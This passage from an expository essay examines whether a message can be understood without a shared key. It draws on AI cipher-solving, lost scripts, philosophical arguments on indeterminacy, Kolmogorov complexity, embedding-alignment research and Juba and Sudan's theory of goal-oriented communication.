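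Jaff steered the model away from ciphers that could support many plausible answers and from those that the most people had failed to solve. Other leading models had not produced a verified solution after months of trying. AI has also solved ciphers other than the Urquhart one. Kitson (2026), in *'Mixed feelings' as AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, reports that an engineer with little knowledge of code-breaking used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read an enciphered 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who maintains an online list of unsolved ciphers, says that people using AI have solved most of them since mid-September 2026. He expects some of the others to remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help.

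The models could not have memorized the solutions to these ciphers, but they had been exposed to the underlying languages. A model that has read a lot of English can immediately tell when a trial key produces English. It cannot check a trial decoding this way if the message comes from a civilization whose language nobody has seen.

Researchers have also tried codes that are new to the models. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026), one model encoded a three-letter object as eight characters, each p or w, and a second model had to pick the object out of 20 candidates. As the game went on, a third model rewrote the receiver's instructions, which came to include a general procedure instead of a list of known messages. The receiver converts the characters to a number, writes it as three base-6 digits and looks up a letter for each digit. The receiver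 was also told the form of the messages and objects and got feedback on earlier rounds, neither of which the reader of an interstellar message would have.

Even an invented task may resemble something in a model's training data. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes tests based on made-up linguistic rules, some of which used pairs of letters that are very rare in English to make earlier exposure less likely. The researchers still could not rule out exposure, because that would require a model whose training they could inspect fully, and they thought such a model would probably be too weak to follow the rules reliably.

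### What the deciphered scripts had

Lost scripts are a harder test of reading without a key. Scholars have learned to read some and have failed with others for more than a century, and the help available to them differed between the two groups.

| Script | Parallel text in a known language | Language of the script | Other help | Can scholars read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian hieroglyphs | Greek, on the Rosetta Stone | related to Coptic, which scholars knew | royal names such as Ptolemy | yes, since the 1820s |
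| Linear B (Greece and Crete) | none | Greek | many inscriptions, and place names such as Knossos | yes, since 1952 |
| Linear A (Crete) | none | unknown | likely sounds for about 60 signs | no, apart from sounding out many of the signs |
| Indus script (Pakistan and India) | none | unknown | very little, with about five signs in a typical text | no |

AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026) explains that Alice Kober and Michael Ventris studied where each Linear B sign tended to occur and how the signs changed from one form of a word to another. A sign that often comes first, for example, is more likely to be a vowel. They could analyze this structure without knowing the language, but the tablets became readable only because the language turned out to be Greek.

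Linear A, which shares about 60 signs with Linear B, is close to a control for that success. Scholars can use the shared signs to guess how much of Linear A sounded, but they do not know what the sounds mean. The comparison is imperfect because far fewer Linear A inscriptions survive, and many are inventories that reveal little about the language. Still, it suggests that knowing the sounds is not enough when the language is lost. In June 2026 experts were reviewing a claim by the engineer Tom Di Mino that Linear A records an extinct relative of Hebrew. If he is right, Linear A too will have been deciphered through a known related language.

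A recent attempt on the Indus script shows how easily a decipherment can go wrong. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) reports that the data scientist Siva Raj and a collaborator, working with Claude, claimed in November to have deciphered 150 signs. Their program guessed what each sign depicts, such as a fish, and translated the guess into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda. It then compared how well names in each language fitted the seals, and Tamil fitted best. As a control, the pair scrambled the order of the signs and ran the test again.

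That control can detect a method that finds names in any jumble of signs, but it doesn't show whether the step from picture to word is so flexible that almost any language would fit. The critic Harsha Garlapati put Japanese through the same code and got a "reading" of the same seal. With about five signs in a typical text and no known language to check against, there are few ways to show that a reading is wrong. Some scholars doubt that the signs represent a language at all, and think they may be more like coats of arms.

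The scribes who used these scripts were not trying to teach strangers, so the scripts may make decoding look harder than it would be with a well-designed message. But the scribes were human, and scholars can recognize a Linear A tablet as an inventory without understanding its language because they too live in societies that count and store goods. A reader on another planet might not share even that experience.

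In every trial described here, the solver was a person, a program that people had designed, or a model trained on human text, and the messages came from humans or their machines. Heller says a truly blind test is impossible on Earth because modern communication has connected all its scientific cultures. The successes therefore show only that readers who have a great deal in common with a message's sender can decode it.

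The failures may tell designers more than the successes. If a physicist struggles where a message moves from mathematics to physics, or if an image takes thousands of hours to interpret after its form is known, a recipient with less in common with the sender is unlikely to find these steps easier. A much better reasoner might manage them, but only if the message contained enough evidence to distinguish the intended reading from others that fit.

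## Whether structure alone can fix what a message means

A sender can usually clarify an ambiguous symbol by adding examples. In the opening of CosmicOS, one name could mean "equals" or "is at least as large as", and a few statements about unequal numbers would show which. But some philosophers argue that certain rival readings fit every example a sender could add. If they are right, symbols and the relations between them can't fix what a message is about, and the reader needs help from outside the message.

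### Readings that fit every example

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit there are also attached rabbit parts, and "gavagai" could mean those. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but must first translate the local expression for "is the same as". Someone who prefers "rabbit parts" can translate that expression as "belongs with", and every answer will still fit. Quine concluded that two translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict. He called this the indeterminacy of translation.

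Quine's linguist can see the rabbit, but the reader of an interstellar message may have only marks and the pattern they form. The mathematician Max Newman described the problem with this in 1928, in a reply to Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the external world, meaning how its parts are related but not what the relations are. Newman replied that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing. Suppose someone tells us only that there are three things, and that some relation holds from the first to the second and from the second to the third. A relation can be any list of pairs, so a cup, a spoon and a plate fit this description if we list (cup, spoon) and (spoon, plate), and any other three objects would fit in the same way. A purely structural description therefore conveys little more than how many things there are. Russell accepted the criticism.

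Hilary Putnam gave a related argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), which applies even when the words already have meanings. Let a, b and c name Mercury, Venus and Earth, and let R mean "is nearer the Sun than". Then aRb, aRc and bRc are all true. Now let a name Earth and c name Mercury, and change R to mean "is farther from the Sun than". aRb now means that Earth is farther from the Sun than Venus, which is also true. The other two statements remain true, and so does every other true statement a sender can build from these words with "and", "not", "every" and "some". The same method works for any collection of things and any way of exchanging them, as long as R is changed to match, though the new R usually has no simple description.

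David Lewis answered that some relations are more natural than others, and that a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits its use. This would exclude the arbitrary list of cups and spoons. Putnam had already objected to answers of this kind, on the grounds that a statement about what words refer to is just more text, which someone can reinterpret like the rest. Lewis replied that naturalness constrains reference whether or not anyone says so. If Lewis is right, a distant reader could often find the right meaning by looking for natural relations. But "nearer" and "farther" are equally natural, so his rule still leaves two candidates in the planets example.

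### Swapping i for −i

Mathematics has an exact case of two candidates that no statement can separate. The number i is a square root of −1, but so is −i, since (−i)² = i² = −1. Suppose the sender introduces a symbol J with the line J × J = −1. The reader can't tell which of the two roots the sender has in mind. Later equations don't help either, as we can see by replacing i with −i in a product:

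(a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i

(a − bi)(c − di) = (ac − bd) − (ad + bc)i

Replacing i with −i leaves real numbers unchanged and turns every true equation built from sums and products into another true equation. For example, (2 + i)(1 + 3i) = −1 + 7i becomes (2 − i)(1 − 3i) = −1 − 7i.

In mathematics, a symmetry is a relabeling that preserves every relation in a structure. Symmetries can leave a message ambiguous even to a reader who understands "plus", "times" and "equals". The whole numbers have no such symmetry. Once the reader knows which number comes first and what "next" means, every number has only one possible place, which makes counting a good way to begin a message.

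The reader's choice of root makes no difference within mathematics, but it starts to matter when someone ties i to something physical. Physicists usually describe a wave with e^(−iωt), while electrical engineers write e^(jωt), where j is their name for i. Someone who moves a formula from one field to the other without noticing the different convention can get a sign wrong.

### Left and right

In 1964, the science writer Martin Gardner posed a physical version of this puzzle, which he named the Ozma problem after Project Ozma, Drake's 1960 search. The task is to explain "left" to listeners on another planet using only radio pulses, when the sender and listeners have no lopsided object they can both examine.

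The obvious ways to explain left and right fail. The listeners may lay out a picture in mirror image, as they could with the Arecibo grid. Telling them that on Earth the Sun rises to the right of someone facing north doesn't help, because north is the pole above which the planet appears to turn anticlockwise, and listeners who don't know left from right don't know which way that is. A compass needle swings to one side near an electric current, but the sender would have to explain which end of the needle is north. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids, but life elsewhere might use their mirror images.

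The problem would be easy if both sides could identify the same stars. Four stars that don't lie in one plane are enough, because from the first star the other three appear in either clockwise or anticlockwise order. The list of star clusters in *A Beacon in the Galaxy* should therefore let any reader who manages to match it to the sky tell left from right, since only one of its two mirror forms will fit. Gardner excluded such landmarks to ask whether the laws of nature alone would be enough.

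Until 1956 physicists generally assumed that no description of an experiment could establish which side "left" means. They believed that the mirror image of any possible process is also possible, a principle called conservation of parity. Gravity, electromagnetism and the strong nuclear force do obey it, so experiments with these forces fit either meaning of "left". Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues at the US National Bureau of Standards then tested the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. They cooled cobalt-60 to just above absolute zero and lined up its spinning nuclei with a magnetic field. If parity held, the decaying nuclei would emit equal numbers of electrons in both directions along the axis of spin. More came out at one end, and when the team reversed the field, more came out at the other.

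With this result, which Wu's team published in 1957, a sender can define "left" in four steps:

1. Identify cobalt-60 by its 27 protons and 33 neutrons.
2. Ask the listeners to cool some and line up its nuclei with a coil of wire that carries a current.
3. Ask them to find the end where more of the emitted electrons come out, and to look at the coil from there.
4. Explain that the electrons in the wire are going around in the direction we call anticlockwise. From the top of the coil, they move to the left.

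Listeners made of antimatter would use anti-cobalt and get the answer backwards. Particles called neutral kaons offer a way to catch this mistake. In 1964, James Cronin, Val Fitch and colleagues found that the decays of these particles violate a symmetry between matter and mirror-image antimatter. Physicists later found that the long-lived kind of kaon produces positrons, the antimatter version of electrons, slightly more often than electrons. The sender can therefore explain that our atoms contain whichever of the two particles these kaons produce less often.

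The sender's instructions still consist of symbols and relations, but the listeners now have a piece of cobalt in front of them that behaves differently from its mirror image. This doesn't refute Putnam, since someone could reinterpret the words for cobalt and electrons too. But it does show how listeners can rule out a rival reading in practice, if the two readings predict different results in their laboratory. No experiment could show which square root of −1 the sender calls i unless the sender had first tied i to something physical, such as an anticlockwise quarter turn.

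### Why different minds might choose the same reading

Most rival readings are clumsier than the intended one rather than perfect mirror images of it. A reader may reject a reading like "attached rabbit parts" just because it is more trouble to use. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the computer scientist Minsky (1985) argued that aliens would think enough like us to converse with us, because every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of them. A mind that didn't group features into objects would never see the same thing twice, so it couldn't learn from experience. If that is right, Quine's speakers probably do have a word for rabbits, because a rabbit is easier to keep track of than all its parts.

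Minsky also argues that simple ideas are sparse, meaning that an idea close to a simple one is usually either identical to it or far more complicated. He and his student Daniel Bobrow ran the first few thousand Turing machines, which are minimal computers defined by short lists of rules. Some stopped at once, many erased their input, and most got stuck in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly lengthened a string of symbols by one. Minsky concluded that any mind searching through simple processes would find counting long before it found an alternative.

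He also suggests trying to change arithmetic a little. If we leave out 4 and say that 2 + 2 is 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once everything is consistent again, we have only renamed the old numbers. If we make 139 equal to 145, then 6 must equal 0 and 4 + 5 must equal 3, and the resulting arithmetic is useless for counting real things.

Minsky calls his own arguments "very weak". He expects sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which can vary in many ways, and he warns that we are bad at judging which of our ideas are simple. For example, standing on two feet feels easy but takes elaborate machinery in the brain. His experiment also used one particular notation for rules, and a different notation could put different machines first.

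He applies sparseness to the old worry that what one person means by "green" might be what another means by "blue". He argues that one of the two meanings is probably much more complicated, so both people will have built the simpler one. This argument may work for colors, but it can't help with i and −i, or with left and right in a world that obeys parity, because the two readings are equally simple.

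Hofstadter reached a similar conclusion in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He argues that if intelligent beings everywhere respond to a pattern in the same way, we should treat the meaning as part of the pattern. He compares meaning to mass, which belongs to an object itself, unlike weight, which depends on where the object is. He is responding to the view that a message has no meaning of its own and merely sets off something in the reader, as a button on a jukebox sets off a song. On that view, a reader needs rules for reading the message, then rules for applying those rules, and so on without end. Hofstadter replies that the series ends because brains are physical objects that respond to patterns without further instructions.

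Hofstadter thought that only some messages have this sort of meaning. He imagined two records sent through space. The Bach record is full of internal regularities that its finders might recognize, while the record of John Cage's chance music means little to anyone who doesn't know the culture it came from. He also thought that a DNA molecule might reveal its purpose to someone with the right chemistry, but that its sequence of letters, sent alone, almost certainly would not.

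### Whether "simplest" means the same thing to everyone

Minsky's argument depends on different reasoners agreeing about which ideas are simple, and so, in large part, does Hofstadter's. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string, is the standard attempt to define simplicity without reference to anyone's taste. But a program has to run on some machine. Write K_U(s) for the complexity of a string s on a machine U that is universal, which means that it can imitate any other machine if it has the right instructions. The invariance theorem holds that for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string s,

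|K_U(s) − K_V(s)| ≤ c.

We can prove this by putting a program that makes U imitate V in front of the shortest program that produces s on V. Together they produce s on U, so K_U(s) is at most K_V(s) plus the length of the imitation program. Swapping U and V gives the bound in the other direction. The constant c is the length of the longer of the two imitation programs, so it depends on the machines but not on the string.

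In a passage that appears in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov supposed that the constant would be hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands for reasonable machines. The complexity of *War and Peace* would then be practically the same on all of them.

In a short message, a few hundred bits can change which reading a reader prefers. Suppose that on machine U the intended reading takes 300 bits and a rival takes 400. If c is 200, the intended reading could take as many as 500 bits on machine V, and the rival as few as 200. A reader whose reasoning resembled V would then choose the rival. The intended reading is certain to stay shorter only if the gap on U is larger than 2c, which is 400 bits here. The Arecibo message has 1,679 bits, so if c were 850, even the gap between a perfect explanation and a bare list of the digits would be too small to guarantee that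 every reader preferred the explanation.

A longer message helps rule out a rival reading if the rival keeps failing to explain new lines. Each unexplained line makes the rival's description longer, so the gap between its length and that of the intended reading eventually exceeds any constant. A longer message doesn't help if a short rule turns the intended reading into the rival. Adding "swap i and −i" or "exchange left and right" to the end of a program that produces the intended reading makes it produce the rival, so the two complexities differ by no more than the length of that instruction, however long the message is.

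The theorem also allows machines that no one would call reasonable. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a universal machine on which a row of zeros is more complex than any other string of the same length. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives a more extreme example, which starts with the recorded results of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine that runs on random digits has about a 1 in 2^1,000,000 chance of printing that string. A second machine prints the string if its first input digit is 0, and otherwise treats the remaining digits as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is still universal, but it prints the string more than half the time.

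Müller hoped to show mathematically that such a machine is unnatural, based on the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The strange machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single 1, but the ordinary one needs the whole million-digit string to imitate the strange one. After a universal machine reads a digit, it behaves from then on like some other machine, so feeding it random digits produces a random walk among machines. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine, regardless of where it started, those shares would measure how natural the machines are.

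Müller proved that no such stable shares exist for the set of all universal machines. He constructed an endless chain of such machines in which the first leads to the second with probability 1/2, the second to the third with probability 3/4, the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at the first machine has at least that chance of never returning to it.

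The walk does settle down within some smaller families of machines. But if we scramble the outputs of every machine in such a family in the same way, we get another family that works just as well, and nothing in the mathematics favors the original. Müller compares scrambling to renaming the objects that the strings describe, which is very close to Putnam's exchange of planets. He argues, but doesn't prove, that every other attempt to find a natural machine will have the same problem. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing an encoding scheme, and that it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural. However, the two sides in first contact have no common encoding.

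Unlike an arbitrary machine, a living reader with the limited resources Minsky describes would be unlikely to store a million random digits in its brain, so its sense of simplicity may well be close to ours. But this is a guess about evolution and physics, and it doesn't follow from the invariance theorem.

### Translating without parallel texts

People trying to understand whales have a similar problem, because nobody is fluent in both whale communication and English. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, worked out when a learner could translate without examples of the same text in both languages. They count a translation as correct if it matches that of an imaginary mermaid who knows both languages. This assumes that a correct translation exists, which Quine would have disputed.

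The learner has a collection of whale texts, a set of possible translators, and a model of how plausible any English text is. It picks the translator whose output is most plausible overall. For example, a language model rates a calf nursing from its mother as over 1,000 times more likely than a calf nursing from its father. A translator that always translated "reef" as "ocean basin" might produce one plausible sentence, but it would eventually produce an implausible one, such as a sentence that places sea turtles on the deep ocean floor.

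One of their models represents a language as a network of facts, such as which animal eats which. They illustrate it with three Welsh sentences, *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*, and four English ones, "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks" and one about what herring eat. *Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only *siarc* appears twice in one sentence, as "sharks" does in English, so *siarc* matches "sharks". That makes *eog* "salmon" and *bennog* "herring".

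For random networks of this kind, they proved that the learner's error rate is almost certainly at most a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m),

where n is the number of things the English network covers, r is the number the whales talk about, d is the average number of links per thing, α measures how far the two networks agree (from 0 to 1), and m is the number of whale sentences. More sentences reduce only the second term. The first term gets smaller only if the networks agree better or have more links, so a richer language is easier to translate.

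Sending a great many connected facts may still not fix what a message means. The model leaves out the problem of i and −i, because a large random network almost never has a symmetry. The learner also starts with a model of plausible translations, which a reader on another planet would lack. In a second model, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed cases with ambiguities that no method can reliably resolve. They also raise the possibility that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. The two might notice the fault only when something they were trying to do together went wrong.

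### Matching separately trained AI models

AI models provide a practical test. An embedding model turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two such models often give the same text unrelated lists. But in 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks are converging on the same statistical representation of the world. If they are right, the pattern of distances between texts should be much the same in each model, and a program might use that pattern to translate one model's lists into the other's.

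Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a program called vec2vec to do this. They gave it a million embeddings from each of two models, with no text in common. The program learned to translate in both directions under three requirements. Translated embeddings had to look like real ones from the other model, a round trip had to end near its starting point, and the relations between texts had to stay the same. They tested whether each translated embedding was closer to its true counterpart than to any of 8,191 others. Across 20 pairings of five text models, it was closer 82% to 100% of the time.

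The program did much worse with unfamiliar material. On medical records, its accuracy ranged from 1% to 60% when the models came from different families. With CLIP, a model trained partly on images, it ranged from about zero to 72%. Training was also unreliable, as only 3 of 15 runs for a pair of unrelated models reached 80% accuracy.

Later tests confirmed that different models often share a pattern, but that finding it can be difficult and vec2vec is unreliable at it. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) found vec2vec at or near chance on five of ten pairings of text models, while a newer method was almost perfect on all ten. When *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026) tried matching images with text, vec2vec failed in all 105 runs and a simpler version of it failed in 94. Another method, which pooled several models of each kind, never failed. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* also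 notes that without any known matching pairs, nobody can tell which runs succeeded.

Symmetry can cause failures that a better search would not fix. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, trained one small network to do arithmetic in two invented languages with no words in common. The arithmetic used the numbers 0 to 112 and wrapped around like a clock. From addition alone, a learner can't tell which number is which. For example, doubling every number turns each correct sum into another correct sum (3 + 5 = 8 becomes 6 + 10 = 16), and 12,656 relabelings keep every sum correct. The researchers then checked whether the network represented a number the same way in both languages. In the table, 1 means that the two representations point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

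| What the network learned | Relabelings that keep everything correct | Answers these leave in place | Similarity between the two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12,656 | none | 0.015 |
| Addition, taught twice | 12,656 | none | 0.003 |
| Addition and subtraction | 112 | 0 | 0.792 for 0, and 0.032 for the rest |
| Addition and picking the larger number | 1 | all | 0.843 |

Teaching addition a second time made no difference. Subtraction singles out 0, because a − a is always 0, and the network aligned 0 across the two languages but little else. Picking the larger of two numbers depends on their order, so only the original labeling fits, and the two languages then aligned broadly. But reading one language's answers with the other's vocabulary would still have given the right answer only 12.5% of the time. Removing the symmetry made it possible for the languages to match, but the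 network achieved only a partial match.

Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, proved a general version for separately trained models. Under their assumptions, distances and frequencies determine the correct match between two models if and only if the data have no symmetry. They also showed that exact symmetries are rare, because a tiny change in the data can destroy one. But a near-symmetry still caused errors when they matched models of celebrity faces. Of 35 runs, 28 succeeded. The other seven failed because of a version of the Ozma problem. A collection of photographs looks almost the same after a left-right flip, so the program matched most faces to their mirror images.

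The remedy was for both sides to observe the same landmarks, as Gardner's listeners had to. In a test with points spread evenly over a sphere, no method could have found the right rotation from two separate samples. When both sides had the same points in an unknown order, the program recovered the rotation exactly.

Most of these systems had far more in common than two civilizations would. The models that Jha and colleagues matched had all trained on human text, and the passages on both sides came from a single collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers. Riemenschneider and Frank put both languages in one network. The face models had trained on the same photographs. The lung-cell models that Syrota and colleagues used had less in common because they had trained on different cells, but those cells came from the same kind of human tissue. In that test, the program found the exact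 counterpart for up to 38% of 10,000 cells. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports similar translations between brain scans of different people, who share a species and a visual system.

It is also unclear how far the models converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can score as more similar because of their size alone. After correcting for this, the paper found that models of images and of text still agreed about which items were close neighbors, but most of the apparent agreement about the overall arrangement disappeared.

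*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) identifies conditions under which models of different kinds of data must learn the same representation, apart from a rotation. For one family of training methods, it is enough that the data depict the same world and that both models learn from pairs of observations that link the same states of that world. Two civilizations would meet the first condition because they would observe the same kinds of atoms and perhaps some of the same stars. They might not meet the second, because different senses and needs could lead them to link their observations differently.

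## What two-way exchange makes possible

A reader who can only study a message may never discover a misreading. Two parties who can answer each other can try something and see whether it works. The computer scientists Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan built a theory of communication on this difference.

Juba and Sudan's *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), a preliminary version of their 2008 paper, begins with an extraterrestrial, Alice, who contacts a human, Bob, by radio. As in the Ozma problem, the two might never notice if their code book swapped "left" with "right". Juba and Sudan concluded that a theory has to accept such an exchange as a success, because neither Alice nor Bob could tell it from a correct one. But it can't accept every exchange, since Bob gains nothing if Alice stays silent. They therefore asked what Bob wants from the conversation.

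Their everyday example is a computer that has to print a page on a printer whose format it doesn't know. Every bit arrives intact, but the two machines have no common language. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (2009), Goldreich, Juba and Sudan extended the approach from computational problems to goals of any kind.

### A user, a server and a referee

The user is the party with a goal, and the server is the party whose help it needs. The environment is everything else, including whatever the user wants to change. In a warehouse example from *Compatibility among Diversity* (Juba, 2013), the user sends commands over a network, the server is the software that controls a robot, and the environment is the building and its goods. The user and server each follow a strategy, a rule that turns their current state and incoming messages into a new state and outgoing messages.

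A referee is a mathematical test of whether the user has achieved the goal. It applies to the state of the environment, such as whether a crate is now in the right place, and nobody has to carry it out. The theory needs a test of something that doesn't depend on anyone's language, like the crate's position, because the user could be facing any of many servers, so the bits that pass between user and server have no fixed meaning.

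A server is helpful for a goal if at least one user strategy can achieve the goal with it. That strategy must work no matter what messages the server has received before. Juba and Sudan explain this condition with an Alice who answers yes-or-no questions correctly but reverses her answer whenever a secret coin toss comes up heads. Bob can't use her answers because he doesn't know the tosses, although someone who knew them could.

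A universal user achieves the goal with every helpful server, without knowing in advance which one it is communicating with. For example, if at least one computer can print on a given printer, a universal user can print on it too.

Goldreich and colleagues use two simple printers to show why a user may need feedback to work with an unfamiliar partner. The environment gives the user one bit at a time to print. The first printer prints each bit it receives, while the second prints the opposite. Both are helpful, because a user that knows which printer it has can send the right bits. But if the user doesn't know, any bit it sends will come out wrong on one of the two printers, so no single strategy works with both without feedback. If the user can see whether the last bit came out correctly, it can start by sending each bit unchanged and switch to sending the opposite after an error.

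Feedback also helps with focal points. In the earlier three-option example, an agent of kind A and one of kind B matched only 17% of the time. If B keeps to its choice and A can see each miss, A needs at most three tries.

### Checking success from one's own side

Sensing is the user's ability to check from its own observations whether an exchange is achieving its goal. Formally, a sensing function takes what the user has observed and returns either "success" or "no success yet". For a finite goal, meaning a task that ends, such as printing one page, it needs two properties:

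- **Safety:** when the function returns "success", the user has achieved the goal, apart from very rare errors.
- **Viability:** with a given server, some practicable strategy always makes the function return "success".

A function that always returns "success" is viable but unsafe, and one that never does is safe but not viable. A good function may still miss some successes. In the warehouse, an obstruction may block a camera's view of where the robot leaves a crate. This is acceptable if the user can clear the obstruction or have another robot confirm the delivery.

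The sender can get feedback without a reply. *A Theory of Semantic Communication* (2022) distinguishes active feedback, which the receiver sends, from passive feedback, which the sender collects by observation, for example by seeing a change in the receiver's behavior.

Sensing is harder when the user couldn't work out the answer itself. Suppose a weak computer asks a far more powerful one to solve a problem. The weak computer can't repeat the calculation, but for many problems it can ask further questions that would almost certainly expose a false answer. Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof. Juba and Sudan proved that these proofs let a universal user solve any problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They also proved that for problems outside PSPACE, no user can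 succeed with every helpful server if the servers' languages are sufficiently varied.

PSPACE is also the limit for a user that understands its partner perfectly but doesn't trust it. A later theorem helps to explain why the two limits agree. If a sensing function is safe with every helpful server, it is safe with every server, including a hostile one. This is because any server that misleads a certain user can be changed to give real help to anyone whose messages begin with a row of zeros longer than anything this user would send. The changed server counts as helpful because it helps somebody, but it still misleads the original user, so a sensing function that is safe with every helpful server must be safe with it too.

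### How to use an unknown printer

The main theorem for finite goals, as Juba states it, is that one user strategy can achieve a goal with every server in a set if and only if some sensing function is safe for the set and viable with each server in it. In *Universal Semantic Communication II*, Juba and Sudan (2008) proved an earlier version, in which strangers can achieve a goal exactly when the user can verify some condition sufficient for it.

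One direction of the proof assumes a strategy that succeeds with every server in the set. The strategy's decision to stop can then serve as a sensing function. This function is viable because the strategy eventually stops with every server, and safe because the user has achieved the goal whenever the strategy stops.

The other direction relies on trying strategies in order and checking the results. For example, a laptop might have to print a page on an unknown printer, with a camera over the output tray to compare each printed sheet with the intended page.

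1. The laptop lists all possible programs for driving a printer. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so the laptop can go through them in order of length.
2. It runs a program for a limited time and looks at the tray.
3. If a sheet matches the page, it stops. Otherwise it goes on to another program.
4. Some programs never finish, so the laptop works in rounds. In round i it runs the first i programs, and gives the program in position j a total of 2^(i−j) steps.

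The printer is helpful, so a working program is on the list and will eventually get enough time. Viability guarantees that the laptop can find a program whose success the camera will detect, and safety guarantees that the laptop won't stop at a wrong one. Suppose the working program is tenth on the list and needs 1,024 steps. It gets them in round 20. By then the laptop has used about two million steps, nearly all on programs that don't work.

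The more attempts the user makes, the more reliable its sensing has to be. If the camera has a one in a million chance of registering each wrong attempt as a success, a million wrong attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. Juba and Sudan therefore have Bob repeat each check many times. The method also requires that failed attempts do no lasting damage. If a wrong command could jam the printer permanently, no strategy would work after every possible history, so the printer would not count as helpful.

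At the end the laptop has found one program that lets it print, but it may not have learned the printer's language. Juba considers learning a partner's whole code too ambitious, partly because of Quine's indeterminacy of translation. If success is judged by whether the goal is met, swapping "left" and "right" does no harm until the goal depends on the difference. If Bob then asks Alice to turn a screw and can see which way it moves, he can correct the mistake.

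### What a password costs

The laptop's search soon becomes impractical. There are about 2^L programs of length L, so each extra bit in the shortest working program roughly doubles the search. Goldreich and colleagues call their results a proof that success is possible and advise against using the method in practice.

They also proved that no method can do much better with every helpful server. Suppose each server ignores any message that does not begin with its own k-bit password. All these servers are helpful, because a user that knows the password can work with them. Until a user guesses the password, it gets no reply and learns only that its guesses so far were wrong. Each message tests only one password, so if the password is chosen at random, the chance of finding it within m messages is at most m/2^k. A user that is compatible with all the servers will therefore need on the order of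 2^k attempts with some of them.

| Password length | Possible passwords | Time to try them all at 1,000 per second | Time at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | about 17 minutes | about a thousandth of a second |
| 60 bits | about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | about 37 million years | about 37 years |

If the server were ten light years away and the user waited for a reply after each guess, each guess would take 20 years, and trying every possible 20-bit password would take about 21 million years. The user could instead send every guess in one transmission. This would require only about 21 million binary digits for a 20-bit password, but for a 60-bit password the transmission would last more than two million years at a million digits per second.

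Greater intelligence doesn't help the user find the password, since wrong guesses give no clues to it, but better feedback would. If the server revealed how many bits of each guess were correct, the user could change one bit at a time and find a 60-bit password in at most 61 attempts. Juba notes that real systems may well provide such feedback, for example by showing how far off an attempt was.

Juba and Sudan (2011), in *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, object to trying simple passwords first because the user and the server's designer may disagree about what is simple. The invariance theorem limits this disagreement to a constant number of bits, c, but c extra bits multiply the length of the search by 2^c. A constant of 200 bits is modest when comparing descriptions of a long message, but it would make this search too long to finish in practice.

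### Beliefs about likely partners

Most servers are not designed to keep strangers out. Files for a PostScript printer, for example, begin with the characters `%!PS-Adobe`. These ten characters take up 80 bits in the usual encoding, so a user guessing blindly would face about 10²⁴ possibilities. But the printer's designers chose the header as a label rather than a secret, and a programmer who has seen such files would try it almost at once.

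Juba and Sudan capture this difference with probabilities. The server's designers have beliefs Q about which user strategies, or protocols, the server will meet. The user has beliefs P about which protocols a typical server accepts. The agreement between them is

α = the sum, over all protocols, of the smaller of P and Q.

Suppose the designers expect 60% of users to send PostScript and 40% to send PDF, while the user thinks PDF and plain text are equally likely. PDF is the only protocol that both consider possible. The designers give it a probability of 40% and the user gives it 50%, so α is the smaller value, 0.4. In general, α ranges from 0 when the two sets of beliefs have nothing in common to 1 when they are identical.

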